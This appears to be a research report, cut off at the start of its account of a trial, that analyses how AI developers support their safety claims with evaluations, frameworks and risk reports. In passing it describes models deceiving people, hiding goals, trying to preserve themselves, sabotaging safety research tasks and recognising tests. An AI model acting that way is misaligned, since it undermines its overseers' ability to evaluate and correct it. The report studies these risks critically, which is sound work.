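# Trends in the evidence behind AI developers' published safety claims

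## What do AI developers publish about safety, and what would count as evidence?

Companies that build large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, publish documents arguing that their models are safe enough to release. They describe how they tested what a model can do, what protections they put around it, and why they decided to release it. They began doing this voluntarily, but laws in California and the European Union now require part of it. People outside the companies have few other ways to judge a model's dangers before its release, so it matters whether the evidence in these documents supports the claims. This is a narrower question than whether the models are safe, because a company can make a poor argument for a model that is in fact safe.

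### Three kinds of document

A *model report* is a developer's account of one model's abilities and safety, normally published around the day of release as a model card, system card or safety report. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, from March 2023, is an early example. OpenAI engaged more than 50 experts, in fields from chemistry and nuclear risk to law and education, to look for dangerous behaviour, and it compared an early version of the model with the better-protected version it launched. It called its protections limited and in some cases brittle, and warned that it had hand-picked the sample answers. The Alignment Research Center, a separate organisation, ran a preliminary test of whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help, and the conclusion was that it was "probably not yet capable" of this. OpenAI did not name a level of ability at which it would have held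 the model back.

A *safety framework* is a developer's standing policy on which abilities count as dangerous, how it tests for them, and how it responds if a model has them. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026. It centres on a table of *capability thresholds*, the levels of a dangerous ability at which the developer must adopt stronger safeguards or make a new decision. One threshold is the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophe. For each threshold, Anthropic lists what it plans to do regardless of its competitors and what it thinks the whole industry should do. It does not promise to carry out the industry-wide measures on its own.

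In a *risk report*, a developer periodically makes a case for how much overall risk its models pose, going beyond the results for one release. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) covers all the company's models, including those that only its own staff use, and considers the models' abilities together with the protections around them. Anthropic expects to publish a report every three to six months.

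### How the documents came about

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), presented at a conference in January 2019, proposed that a record of one or two pages accompany any trained model. The record would list the model's intended uses and break down its performance by group, such as age, sex or skin type. The paper's two examples were cards for a smile detector and a toxic-comment detector. The concern was that a model might fail some people more than others without anyone noticing before it was in use. OpenAI acknowledged the model card as an inspiration for the GPT-4 document it published alongside its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) in mid-March 2023, but by then the subject had widened to include cyberattacks, weapons and models acting on their own.

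On 21 July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, as the law firm Hogan Lovells noted in *White House announces AI companies' voluntary commitments to address AI-related risks*. According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies agreed to have their own staff and outside experts test models for biological, chemical, radiological and cyber dangers and for the capacity to self-replicate. They also agreed to protect unreleased models from theft, reward outsiders who found flaws, and publish a report with each significant new release. The report was to include the safety tests, the model's important limitations and the results of attempts to break it. Companies could withhold findings about dangerous abilities that they could not responsibly disclose, and they accepted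 no deadline. The reporting promise applied only to models more powerful overall than any then on the market, so it did not cover a new model that only matched GPT-4.

The first safety frameworks came two months later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) traces the idea to METR itself, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic put the first version of its policy into effect on 19 September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such frameworks before the next summit, in France. Under the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company was to set thresholds at which a severe risk, unless adequately mitigated, would be intolerable, and to explain how it had chosen them. If it could not keep a model's risks below those thresholds, it would not develop or deploy the model. Each company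 was thus to write its own rule for interpreting results, which the White House text had not required. Companies could withhold details if publishing them would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive information to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit, but they were still to share those details with trusted bodies such as their home governments. By December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks, nine of which used capability thresholds.

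Risk reports are the newest kind of safety publication. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was a trial run, published in October 2025 with one review by an internal team and another by METR. Anthropic published its first regular report in February 2026 and another in August. In August it also raised its estimate of the risk from *misalignment* (models acting on aims their developer did not intend) from "very low" to "low". It cited recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Developers are no longer the only ones publishing risk reports. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with the companies' participation.

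### From a test score to a claim

All these documents depend at some point on a step from "the model scored this" to "the model is safe in this respect". McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, broke that step into parts when they drew up 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological tests. An invented case shows how the parts fit together. Suppose a developer wants to claim that its new model could not give a novice serious help with a biological weapon. In full, the argument might run like this:

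1. A way harm could happen: a few people with undergraduate science training try to produce a known pathogen. What stops most such people is laboratory work that fails for reasons they cannot diagnose.
2. A capability threshold: the developer's framework calls for stronger safeguards once a model can significantly help such people.
3. A related test: 400 multiple-choice questions about failed virology experiments, which are easier than guiding a novice through the real work.
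4. *Elicitation*, the effort to bring out the best performance the model is capable of: the testers remove the model's trained refusals, try several ways of prompting it and keep the best.
5. A result with its uncertainty: 208 right answers, or 52%, give or take five points.
6. A *human baseline*, the score of people on the same test: science undergraduates average 60%.
7. A rule, which the developer fixed before running the test: a score below 60% rules the ability out, and a higher one calls for further testing.

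The 60% line and its reasoning come from a specimen text by McCaslin and colleagues. With all seven links in place, 52% is respectable evidence for the claim, but the evidence weakens quickly as links go missing.

Unless a developer explains how the harm would occur, nobody can tell whether its test questions are the right ones. In an example from McCaslin and colleagues, a hypothetical developer admits that about 30% of its questions concern techniques a weapon-maker would probably not need. If a model scored 52% overall but only guessed at those questions, with four options each, it must have answered about 64% of the relevant questions correctly, which is above the threshold.

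A test score can support a safety claim only if there is a threshold to compare it with. Developers state these thresholds in words, mostly in terms of *uplift*, which is how much better people do with the model's help than without it. OpenAI's framework, as METR quotes it, refers to "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices compared with the tools of 2021. A question-and-answer test measures the model alone. Only a trial in which some people have the model and others do not measures uplift directly, so a developer with nothing but a test score has to argue for what that score implies about uplift.

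A low score is evidence of safety only if the test is no harder than the real task, since a model that fails an easy version of a task presumably cannot do the hard version. If the test is so easy that every new model scores 90%, it has reached *saturation*, meaning it no longer separates safe from dangerous levels of ability. The developer then cannot use it to rule out a danger, even when the danger is absent.

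Poor elicitation can reverse the result. Suppose the testers used the public version of the model, which declines to discuss alarming experiments, and marked each refusal wrong. If 80 of the 192 wrong answers were refusals, the model got 208 right out of the 320 it attempted, or 65%, and the developer can no longer rule anything out (unless the model refused the hard ones). In its public log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) conceded in October 2024 that some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. It thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low. Seven of the twelve frameworks in METR's count included a commitment to full elicitation.

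The margin of error depends largely on the number of questions. If the test had 50 questions instead of 400, the margin for the same 52% score would be about 14 points, so the model's true level might be anywhere from 38% to 66%. The human baseline can change what the score means just as much. If undergraduates average 35% on the test and working virologists average 50%, a model at 52% has scored higher than the average specialist. McCaslin and colleagues point to reports in which developers say a model scored above the human average without clearly defining which humans they mean.

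A developer needs to set its threshold before it sees a model's score. Otherwise it can choose 60% for a model that scored 52% and 70% for one that scored 62%, so that neither crosses the threshold. It also needs to decide in advance how it will handle an inconclusive result. Samadi (2026) compared eight release documents in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* and singled out Anthropic's handling of Claude Opus 4. The company had not established that the model crossed its threshold for weapons but could not rule it out, so it released the model with the stricter protections.

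Some of these gaps matter less because readers can fill them. Anyone who knows the number of questions can roughly estimate the margin of error, and the paper that introduced a public test sometimes gives the human baseline. But nobody outside the company can reconstruct how hard the testers tried or when they settled on the rule.

### Inability, safeguards and behaviour

The score of 52% could support only an *inability claim*, the claim that a model is safe because it cannot do the dangerous thing. If the model had scored 85%, the developer might still have released it on other grounds, but readers could not have used the troubleshooting test to judge those grounds. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the possible grounds by what a developer has to show for each, and Anthropic's February 2026 risk report contains examples of the main ones.

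Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, was not yet good enough to help well-resourced groups make novel biological and chemical weapons. For such a claim, Clymer and colleagues want testers to work out how someone might misuse the model, design tasks that stand in for those plans, and show that the model fails these tasks even after extra training on them. The first step is the weak point because a handful of testers must be about as inventive as everyone who will later use the model.

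Anthropic said that Opus 4.6 had high levels of biological and chemical knowledge, and it did not claim that the model was unable to help with known weapons. It relied instead on automatic filters, vetting of users exempt from the filters, and rewards for people who found ways around them. This is a *safeguards claim*, which holds that a model is safe because protections stop people from using a dangerous ability it may have. Supporting such a claim requires a record of determined attempts to defeat the protections, and that record can go out of date as soon as somebody finds a new method.

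Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by the model itself "very low but not negligible", partly because it did not believe the model had consistent dangerous goals. A claim that a model is unlikely to misbehave needs evidence of how it behaves across a wide range of situations, including rare ones that testers may not think to try. It also needs to account for *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which can make its behaviour in the test unrepresentative. Clymer and colleagues thought in 2024 that showing a model was not deliberately waiting for a better opportunity to misbehave would probably require fundamental research advances. Anthropic also relied on its judgement that the model could not deceive well enough to invalidate the tests of its behaviour, an argument that weakens as models improve.

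Clymer and colleagues expected that as models became more powerful, developers would base their safety claims first on the models' inability to cause harm, then on controls such as monitoring and restrictions, and later on the models' behaviour. The reports have broadly followed this order. This makes reports from different years hard to compare, because OpenAI in 2023 was often defending an easier claim than Anthropic was in 2026.

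### Disclosure, strength of evidence and the developer's own rule

A longer safety report does not necessarily contain better evidence. McCaslin and colleagues state that a developer could meet their standard with "highly flawed" tests, because they grade only whether readers have enough information to spot the flaws. *Redaction*, the removal of non-public information before publication, reduces what readers can check without changing the developer's own evidence. An *outside evaluator*, such as METR or the UK AI Security Institute, tests models or reviews a developer's argument, and can make up for some of this loss. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could judge the argument using information the public did not have.

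A developer can also change its safety threshold without changing the test or how much it discloses. In the invented case, raising the threshold from 60% to 70% would turn a score of 64% from an open question into a pass. Readers can object if they hear about the change, but they may not hear about it if it is a *silent revision*, a material change to a safety framework that the developer's own account of the revision does not identify.

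A developer can also publish a good deal of evidence without setting a fixed limit on acceptable risk. Bowman and colleagues chose the name "risk report" over "safety case" because they were describing the risk as they saw it, without arguing that it met a level fixed beforehand. That is candid, but it limits what readers can learn from a rating. Anthropic itself published the unwelcome news of its move to "low" in August 2026, and Axios reported that the company was not slowing development broadly in response. Readers cannot tell from the "low" rating what rating would have led the company to slow down broadly.

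## Do developers disclose more than they did in 2023?

Some leading developers, especially Anthropic, publish much more about their safety tests than they did two or three years ago. Most publish little about how they build their models, and several now publish less than they used to. The best-known measure of disclosure combines both subjects in one score, so its recent fall is a poor guide to whether developers are publishing less safety evidence.

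### A transparency score that rose and fell

Since October 2023, researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities have run the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies that build large general-purpose AI models. It has 100 *indicators*, which are yes-or-no questions about what a company discloses, and each "yes" earns a point. One indicator is whether the company discloses how much water it used in training. Another is whether it evaluated the model's risks before release and published the results at release.

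*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition, uses 34 indicators about what goes into a model (mainly training data and computing power), 30 about the model itself and 36 about how people use it and what the company does after release. Two researchers independently scored each company on every indicator. They agreed 89% of the time and settled their disagreements by discussion. The companies then saw their scores and could object or supply more information, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

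The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. The table gives the total scores for eight of the nine companies that the researchers scored in both 2024 and 2025. The ninth, AI21 Labs, fell by fewer than ten points to 66. The last column shows how many of the ten indicators on risks and protections each company satisfied in 2025.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change, 2024–25 | Risks and protections, 2025 (of 10) |
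|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | −2 | 5 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | −5 | 7 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | −6 | 3 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | −14 | 7 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | −29 | 1 |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 | −37 | 1 |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 | +16 | 4 |
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 | +31 | 9 |

Much of the rise in 2024 came from a change in method. For the first edition, the researchers searched for public information themselves. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* scored 14 developers on the same 100 indicators, but relied on reports that the companies submitted. In these reports, the companies published information they had never disclosed before, on about 17 indicators each, largely because they had been asked for it.

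Most of the 17-point fall in 2025 came from a change in which companies were included. The nine companies that appeared in both years dropped by five or six points on average, to 49, which accounts for about a third of the fall. Four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged about 22, while five developers that had averaged more than 60 in 2024 were absent.

Even that third is hard to interpret, because the indicators changed too. Of the 100 indicators in 2025, 55 were new, 36 were adapted from old ones and nine stayed the same. Wan and colleagues also made some of them stricter. A company could once earn a point for a vague description of what its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had trained the model to have. Anthropic and Mistral did not write their own reports in 2025, so the researchers compiled them from public sources. Reports compiled by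 the researchers scored about half as much as those written by companies, although companies that decline to write a report may also be more secretive.

Six companies have appeared in all three editions. Their average score rose from 36 in 2023 to 43 in 2025, which suggests a modest improvement, though the same reservations about method apply. Over the same period, Meta fell from first to last among the six, and OpenAI fell from second to fifth.

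The best evidence of a real decline is that companies stopped answering some questions they had answered before. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power in 2024 but named nobody in 2025. Two other cases concern safety more directly. Meta's technical report on Llama 2 listed the kinds of behaviour it had tried to restrict, such as help with terrorism or unqualified medical advice, but Meta gave no such list for Llama 4 and published no technical report on it. In 2024 OpenAI could cite the GPT-4 system card, which described how it caught misuse with automated filters, human reviewers, warnings and bans. For 2025, Wan and colleagues found much less detail on this in the card for o3, a later OpenAI model.

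### What the index shows about risks

The ten indicators in the table's last column make up a tenth of the total score, and the companies rank differently on them than they do overall. OpenAI scored 35 overall, six points behind Google, but satisfied seven of the ten indicators, against Google's three. OpenAI's total is a poor measure of its safety reporting because it lost its points elsewhere, particularly on training data and computing power, where it disclosed almost nothing.

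The 13 companies' results on risk were poor. Twelve published tests of their models' abilities, but Wan and colleagues found only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) that evaluated risks before release and published the results at release. Five named the outside parties they had hired to evaluate risk. Eight described the protections they had trained into the model, but only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published evidence of how well these worked. Seven disclosed *risk thresholds*, the levels of risk at which they would hold back a model or test it further. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies publish more about abilities than risks because high ability scores help sell a model, while published risks could help someone sue them.

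Yes-or-no scoring also gives the same credit to very different disclosures. IBM earned its point for evaluating risk by publishing scores for seven kinds of harm, including violence, deception and substance abuse. Each score was between 0.81 and 0.87, on a scale where higher is better. Anthropic earned the same point for a report with 36 pages of tests on weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy. Anthropic's disclosure is clearly more useful for assessing developers' claims about catastrophic misuse. However, IBM was the only one of the 13 companies to publish the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat its risk tests, and no company did so for tests of its protections.

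The researchers merged and rewrote the Foundation Model Transparency Index's risk indicators for 2025, so the index cannot show whether disclosure about risks has grown since 2023. A newer edition might eventually show a trend, but the December 2025 edition was still the latest on the project's website in July 2026 (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025).

### Longer model reports

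Developers' reports on their models have grown much longer. Anthropic's report for Claude 3.5 in 2024 had a few pages, and its report for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 had more than 200. Much of this growth had happened by July 2025, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, counted the pages in several companies' reports. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Sonnet 4 had 122 pages, OpenAI's on o3 and o4-mini had about 32, and Google's on Gemini 2.5 Pro had 17.

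The Future of Life Institute repeated the comparison in November 2025. It cited page 148 of Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, page 43 of OpenAI's report on GPT-5 and page 20 of a later version of Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The reports must have been at least that long, so all three companies were writing more than they had a few months earlier.

Part of the growth comes from new subjects. Anthropic's 122 pages included 29 on whether the model deceived people, hid its goals or tried to preserve itself, which the institute called the industry's first comprehensive assessment of this kind. Tests of dangerous abilities took up 36 pages, compared with 16 in OpenAI's report, about half its length. Anthropic's report was nearly four times as long as OpenAI's but had a little over twice as many pages on dangerous abilities.

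Page counts can also understate what a company has published. Google put the details of its tests for stealth and *situational awareness* (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances) in a separate 45-page paper. Anthropic described the protections around Claude Opus 4 in a separate 25-page document.

Long reports can still omit important tests. The institute noted that Anthropic's long report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 contained no tests of chemical risk, by Anthropic or by outsiders. xAI's report on Grok 4 covered biological and chemical risk in about a page, but that page included a public test of chemical knowledge. A report's length and list of tests don't show whether the tests were good enough to support an inability claim.

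### Who reports tests of dangerous abilities

The institute's 2025 tables cover four areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI research and development, and *scheming* (a model's covert pursuit of aims its developer did not intend). The next table shows the number of areas in which each company reported any testing, along with a grade from July 2026. Z.ai is a Chinese company formerly called Zhipu.

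| Company | Pages in July 2025 (on dangerous abilities) | Areas tested, July 2025 | Areas tested, November 2025 | Risk-assessment grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 122 (36) | 4 | 4 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 32 (16) | 4 | 4 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 17 (8) | 4 | 4 | C+ |
| Meta | 15 (1) | 2, no figures | 2, no figures | D+ |
| xAI | no report found | 0 | 3 | D− |
| DeepSeek | 22 (0) | 0 | 0 | F |
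| Z.ai | 13 (0) | 0 | 0 | F |
| Alibaba | not covered | not covered | 0 | F |
| Mistral | not covered | not covered | not covered | F |

The clearest change during 2025 was at xAI. The institute found no model report for Grok 3, and the model's announcement included no safety results. For Grok 4, xAI published scores on tests of biological, chemical and cyber knowledge, along with measures of deception and persuasiveness. It relied heavily on public tests, which make its scores easier to compare with other companies', but it did not relate the results to any level of danger in a safety framework. It also reported nothing on AI research and development, a gap that remained in mid-2026.

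The institute assessed the same model, Llama 4, both times, so Meta's entry did not improve in 2025. Meta said that experts had designed tests of whether the model could help people carry out attacks with chemical, biological and other weapons. It did not publish the scores or say what the tests were. Meta's statement counts as a "yes" in a yes-or-no table, but readers have no way to check it.

DeepSeek's 22-page report on its R1 model contained no safety evaluations. The report on Z.ai's GLM-4 had one page of them, with none on the four dangerous areas. In November, the institute found no evaluations in those areas for Z.ai's newer model or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Companies may do some testing that they don't publish, because Chinese rules require them to assess the security of their services before launch and file with regulators. But the institute found no binding national rule in China that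 explicitly covered the most severe risks from advanced AI, so the filings may not cover them either.

The grades in the last column come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which a panel of seven AI researchers and governance specialists reviewed evidence up to 3 June 2026. They are averages of the reviewers' opinions and are less precise than measurements, since each reviewer decided how much weight to give each piece of evidence. They also cover more than disclosure, such as whether outsiders tested the model before release. A separate grade for information sharing is less useful here because it partly depends on whether a company answered the institute's own survey and endorsed a public statement on superintelligence. The grades are still consistent with the tables on which companies give readers something to examine. The panel said that Meta had carried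 out more tests than before, while DeepSeek, Mistral, Alibaba and Z.ai offered little or nothing to assess.

The panel was not very impressed by the three leading companies. Reviewers criticised how narrowly companies defined dangerous abilities and how little they explained their choice of risks. Almost no company had obtained a truly independent review of its evaluations. Only OpenAI disclosed when outside testing took place relative to its own staff's use of the model, and that testing finished only after a period of broad internal use.

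The institute also found that no company had run a human uplift trial, the only direct measure of uplift, on the flagship models it graded. In July 2025, the institute had listed one such trial, on help with acquiring biological weapons, among Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4. Companies may have run trials on models outside the index, but such trials had not become routine even as the companies' reports grew.

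### Models that anyone can download

Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters of an *open-weight* model. The safety evidence published with such a model matters more in one respect, because the developer usually cannot see what people do with the model afterwards or take it back. Developers that release weights may still publish little safety evidence. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba are the best-known open-weight developers in the 2025 transparency index. Of its ten indicators on risks and protections, Meta satisfied one, DeepSeek two and Alibaba none.

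Thousands of other open-weight models come from outside the big companies, many of them adapted from earlier models. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them, as of 11 January 2026. All but two had a model card, and 376 of the cards (75%) contained some safety content. About half mentioned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers.

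Those figures are more encouraging than they should be, because the researchers searched for keywords and so counted passing mentions along with test results. Meta's cards were among the richest in safety keywords, for example, but the Llama 4 card gave no figures for its tests on weapons. Chae and colleagues themselves complain that many safety sections consist of warnings such as "may generate harmful content" and don't explain how anyone tested the model, what went wrong or which attacks defeated its protections.

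More popular models did not have fuller documentation. The number of downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how much the cards covered, but the developer made a clear difference. Google's and Meta's cards used many safety terms, while those for Alibaba's Qwen models, nearly a fifth of the sample, used few. User demand has evidently not been enough to produce good safety documentation.

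Model cards also tend to omit which earlier models contributed to a model's training. Developers often train a model on another model's outputs or feedback, but Chae and colleagues found that they rarely disclose this in any standard way. Someone who downloads the model may therefore be unable to tell whether its refusals of dangerous requests come from its own developer's work or from an earlier model. This matters when a card relies on the earlier model's safety tests, because later training can change the behaviour those tests measured.

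### What readers can check in a long report

Anthropic's mid-2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 is long and detailed but still leaves much open to dispute. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, compares it with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The centre assessed the documents without testing the models, which was hardly possible because Anthropic had shut both down worldwide after a US government order barred foreign nationals from using them.

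Outsiders could not have reproduced several of the card's strongest benchmark results, even with access to the models. Some depended on Anthropic's internal testing software or proprietary methods, others on very large computing budgets or settings that customers could not select. The Simula researchers said this was common across the industry. The problem is more obvious for claims about capability, which rest on high scores, but the same obstacles would prevent an outsider from checking a low score offered as evidence of safety.

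Simula's sharper criticism was about how Anthropic reported three areas in which Mythos 5 was worse than its predecessors. The UK AI Security Institute had found it about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks, which means working against attempts to test and evaluate its behaviour. The model and its safeguards were also less effective at blocking *prompt injection*, malicious instructions hidden in material the model reads, and the model handled conversations about self-harm less well. Anthropic reported all of this in the card, but Simula objected that it did so quietly, under a reassuring headline, and called this the clearest sign that the card presented the model as better than the evidence showed.

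The complaint is therefore about emphasis, and readers may reasonably disagree about it. "Seven times more likely" sounds alarming but could describe a rise from 1% to 7% or from 0.1% to 0.7%, so a fair summary would give the rates as well as the ratio. But few people will read hundreds of pages to check whether the summary at the front is fair. The Simula researchers found comparable declines in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5 and regarded the problem as industry-wide.

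Simula found that Anthropic had disclosed more than OpenAI and Google about how its models compared with competitors' models and about *contamination*, which occurs when a model has seen test questions during training and so scores higher than it should. But Anthropic had also stopped giving certain details about contaminated data that it used to give.

Simula also pointed out a background security measure that lowers the model's performance on some advanced tasks without explicitly telling the user. There may be good reason not to tell users, since a warning could help an attacker get around the measure. But an outside tester who gets a lower score than Anthropic published cannot easily tell whether the published score was too high or the measure had taken effect.

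## How well do reports show that a model lacks dangerous biological or cyber skills?

Reports published in spring 2025 gave poor evidence that models lacked dangerous biological or cyber skills. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published biology scores that matched or beat those of human experts on several tests, yet concluded that their models were not yet dangerous without explaining how the scores supported that conclusion. A randomized trial later suggested that models of that period did not give laboratory beginners a very large advantage, so the conclusions may have been right even though the reports supported them poorly. By late 2026 Anthropic was publishing fuller evidence for a narrower claim. It now argues only that its best models can't replace the experts needed to invent new biological weapons, and no longer that they can't help with known ones.

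### What would rule a danger out

Claims that a model lacks dangerous skills rest on four main kinds of test. The simplest is a set of questions with known answers. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, measures whether a model can identify what went wrong in a laboratory procedure, and ProtocolQA, from the research organisation FutureHouse, tests similar skills. If a model scores clearly below specialists even after testers have tried to draw out its best performance, it probably can't replace them. If it scores above them, the developer needs another reason to call it safe. The developer may have one, because a model can answer questions well and still give a beginner little help in the laboratory.

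In expert red-teaming, specialists spend hours or days trying to get dangerous help from a model, and graders judge the resulting plans. Bad plans are evidence that the model can't give such help if the specialists knew how to use it and had enough time. However, the grades are subjective and often come from a few people.

An uplift trial that finds "no significant difference" does not rule out a danger, because a small trial can miss a large effect. To rule one out, the developer has to say how much uplift would matter and show that the plausible range of results lies below that amount.

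Cyber tests are easier to grade than biological ones. In a *capture-the-flag* challenge, the model breaks into a practice system and retrieves a hidden piece of text, so software can check whether it succeeded. A *cyber range* is a larger practice system that imitates an organisation's network. Failure on these tests is weak evidence that a model lacks the skill unless it had proper tools and several attempts. An attacker can usually try again, so a model that succeeds one time in ten has the ability.

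### Three reports from spring 2025

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) examines how well three developers documented their biology and chemistry question sets. It covers OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed available. The paper assesses them against STREAM, the reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues. STREAM has 28 criteria, but at most 23 apply to any one test because some depend on whether people or a model grades the answers.

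Two analysts independently judged most of the tests against each criterion, and all three authors then met to settle disagreements. Only one analyst made the first assessment of the Gemini report, because time was short. The authors finalised their judgements after sending them to the companies' safety teams for objections.

Across the three reports, 16 of the 23 criteria were each at least partly met for at least one test, and eight of those were fully met for at least one test. No report met the other seven. These totals combine the best parts of all three reports, and no single test came close to them. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for ProtocolQA but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions on biological risk. Anthropic met 11 of 23 for its best-documented test, and Google met 5 of 19 for its best.

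Of the items that no developer supplied, three matter most for a claim that a model lacks a skill: a sample question, full details of elicitation, and the combination of results that would have changed the developer's conclusion. Anthropic tested Opus 4 on 33 private questions about biological weapons, but without a sample, readers could not tell whether these required recalling facts or planning a project. (With so few questions, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 17 points.) Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests, and OpenAI used "indicative thresholds" internally, but neither explained how the results would combine to change its conclusion.

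A score can mislead readers when a report doesn't explain the test's limits. OpenAI gave o3 an easier form of the Virology Capabilities Test, in which the model picks one correct answer from several. Both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%, suggesting that o3 was no better at troubleshooting despite being newer and generally stronger. SecureBio later ran the form it recommends, in which the model has to identify every correct answer. On that form, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%, so the easier form had probably reached its ceiling. Virologists, whose expertise o3 supposedly could not replace, average about 22% on the harder form, half of o3's score. OpenAI had disclosed that it used the single-answer format, and SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation, but OpenAI's report did not warn readers that the format might have hidden an improvement.

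Google's chart compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models and appeared to show steady progress. Reed and colleagues added published expert scores for the same six tests. Gemini scored above the experts on three tests and may have been within the margin of error on the other three. The virology comparison favors Gemini because the experts took a harder version of the test. Even so, readers who see the expert scores are more likely to ask why Google thought the model was safe than those who see only Google's chart.

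The comparison covers only reporting on question sets, not red-teaming or uplift trials, so Anthropic got no credit for a controlled trial it had run on planning and acquiring biological weapons. The companies also wrote their reports before STREAM existed, though they could easily have fixed many of the omissions.

### High scores and reassuring conclusions

Critics had already argued in June 2025 that even the evidence the companies did publish mostly did not support the companies' conclusions.

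OpenAI described its models as "on the cusp" of giving beginners real help with known biological weapons, so it placed them just below its threshold. On one of the four biology tests it reported, o3 did so well that OpenAI said the test was approaching saturation, and on the other three o3 equalled or clearly beat the experts. OpenAI did not explain why these results put o3 below the threshold. For cyber skills, OpenAI judged that its models could not "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, although one model, Deep Research, solved 70% of them without internet access. OpenAI also did not say what score would have been sufficient.

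Anthropic treated Claude Opus 4 as possibly dangerous and gave it stronger protections, but decided that the smaller Sonnet 4 did not need them. It listed thresholds for many tests, mostly without explaining what crossing one would mean or which tests the decision depended on. It repeatedly noted that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, but both could still be dangerous. When it assessed the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic had said that one of its biology tests was saturated and no longer valid for ruling out a danger. It used the same test for the Claude 4 models and reported that they were below the threshold, without mentioning this. For tests on three simulated networks, it reported only that Opus 4 generally did better than Sonnet 3.7, which had succeeded on two of them.

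Google concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not yet "consistently or completely" help people through the key stages of making a weapon. Its red-teaming may have supported that conclusion, but the only weapons results it published were from six multiple-choice tests. The model's cyber scores were low enough to make Google's conclusion about cyber skills plausible, but Google gave no threshold for either set of scores.

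The critics also thought the companies were underestimating their models through poor elicitation. The clearest evidence came from tests of AI research ability. Anthropic reported a score of 0.24 for Sonnet 3.7 on one set of tasks, while METR had got 0.51 from the previous model. Anthropic said the two scores were not directly comparable but did not explain why. Google raised a model's score on its only test of AI research ability from about 0.15 to about 0.72 by counting several attempts instead of one. Neither case proves that the biology scores were too low, but differences this large mean that readers can't rely on a low score unless the developer shows its elicitation was good.

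Some readers objected that the argument was circular unless somebody said what a good test would be and who would decide. Another defended setting very high bars. This reader argued that existing tests required little long-term memory and no learning on the job, so high scores exaggerated how useful a model would be in a real project, and poor elicitation therefore mattered less. The same reader still couldn't see why Anthropic had found one of two similar models potentially dangerous and the other not. This defence is serious, and a laboratory trial was already about to test it, but it helps the companies less than it seems to. If test scores are weak evidence of real danger, low scores can't provide reassurance, even though high scores needn't cause alarm.

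### A trial with 153 beginners

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the trial in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025, and reported it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience to work with either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. The models included o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, the subjects of the three reports above, with the filters that block dangerous requests switched off. Earlier hands-on studies had involved ten people or fewer.

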